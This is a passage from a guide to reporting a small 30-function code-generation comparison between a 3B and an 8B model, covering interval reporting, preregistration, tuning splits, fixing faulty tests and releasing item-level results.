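An abstract has room for only one sentence about the comparison. Chandrahas offers a template that gives the difference, its interval, a paired p-value and the number of items. His example begins "Model A beats Model B", which suits a 3.1-point lead on 1,319 items with an interval from 1.2 to 5.0. Here the interval includes zero, so the sentence might instead be "The 8B model passed five more of the 30 functions than the 3B model (difference 17 points, 95% interval −4 to +35, p = 0.11)."

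### What to fix in advance

Most of the choices in the fuller report can change the result, so a team should write them down before it sees any scores. They include:

- the functions and their tests, and what happens to answers that crash or time out;
- the main comparison, the version of McNemar's test and the significance threshold;
- the margin, if the team hopes to show that the smaller model is as good;
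- the prompt, the decoding settings and the number of generations;
- which answers people will rate for readability, and on what scale.

The number of functions belongs on the list too. Suppose a team tests after 30, 60 and 90 functions, and stops as soon as p is below 0.05. If each test alone has a 5% risk of a false positive, the three together have a risk of about 11%.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers such preregistration best practice. In its version, evaluators also draft the results report before they start work on the model. For a small study, a dated file in a public code repository would provide most of the benefit.

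The network's advice on tuning prompts needs adapting for small sets. Evaluators should never tune a prompt on the items used for the final score, and the network suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute numbers matter more. With 30 functions, the split would leave six to nine for the final test, and a model that passed six of nine would have a Wilson interval from 35% to 88%. It is better to tune on a few extra functions, or on exercises from a public benchmark, and keep all 30 for the comparison.

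Some problems appear only after the run, such as a unit test that rejects correct code. The team should then fix the test, rerun it on both models' answers and report the scores from before and after the fix. Checking only the failures of the model the team expected to win would bias the comparison in that model's favour.

### Releasing the results function by function

The most useful addition to a paper is a file with one row for each function, model and generation:

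```text
function,template,model,generation,passed,rater_1,rater_2
f01,sum_list,3B,1,1,4,3
f01,sum_list,8B,1,1,4,4
f02,sum_list,3B,1,0,,
f02,sum_list,8B,1,1,,
```

For two models and 30 functions, the file has 60 rows. Readers can calculate the exact test or a Bayesian interval if they prefer, and leave out any function they think is faulty. They can use the template column to account for related functions. Another team can later run a third model on the same functions and make a paired comparison with the first two, which is impossible from totals. Both evalci and evalstats accept tables with one row per result.

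*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* uses bootstrap intervals for most of its scores on one test, but Wilson intervals for two results because the outputs for the 678 individual items were unavailable.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing item-level results in a common format, so that researchers can pool them to study which items are informative and which benchmarks have become too easy. In its draft, NIST only asks evaluators to "consider" reporting item-level results. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* proposes also reporting how much each task's result varies between runs.

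The main objection to publishing the tasks is that they can end up in the training data of later models. The Canadian AI Safety Institute therefore advises evaluators to keep part of each test set private, and warns that only withholding a large part substantially reduces the risk. A set of 30 is too small to divide this way. A team that plans to reuse its functions could instead publish the pass/fail table with neutral labels such as "f01", describe how it wrote the tasks, and show a few similar examples from outside the set. Readers could then check all the statistics, but not inspect the tests or run another model on them without the team's help. If the team doesn't plan to reuse the functions, it has little reason to withhold them.
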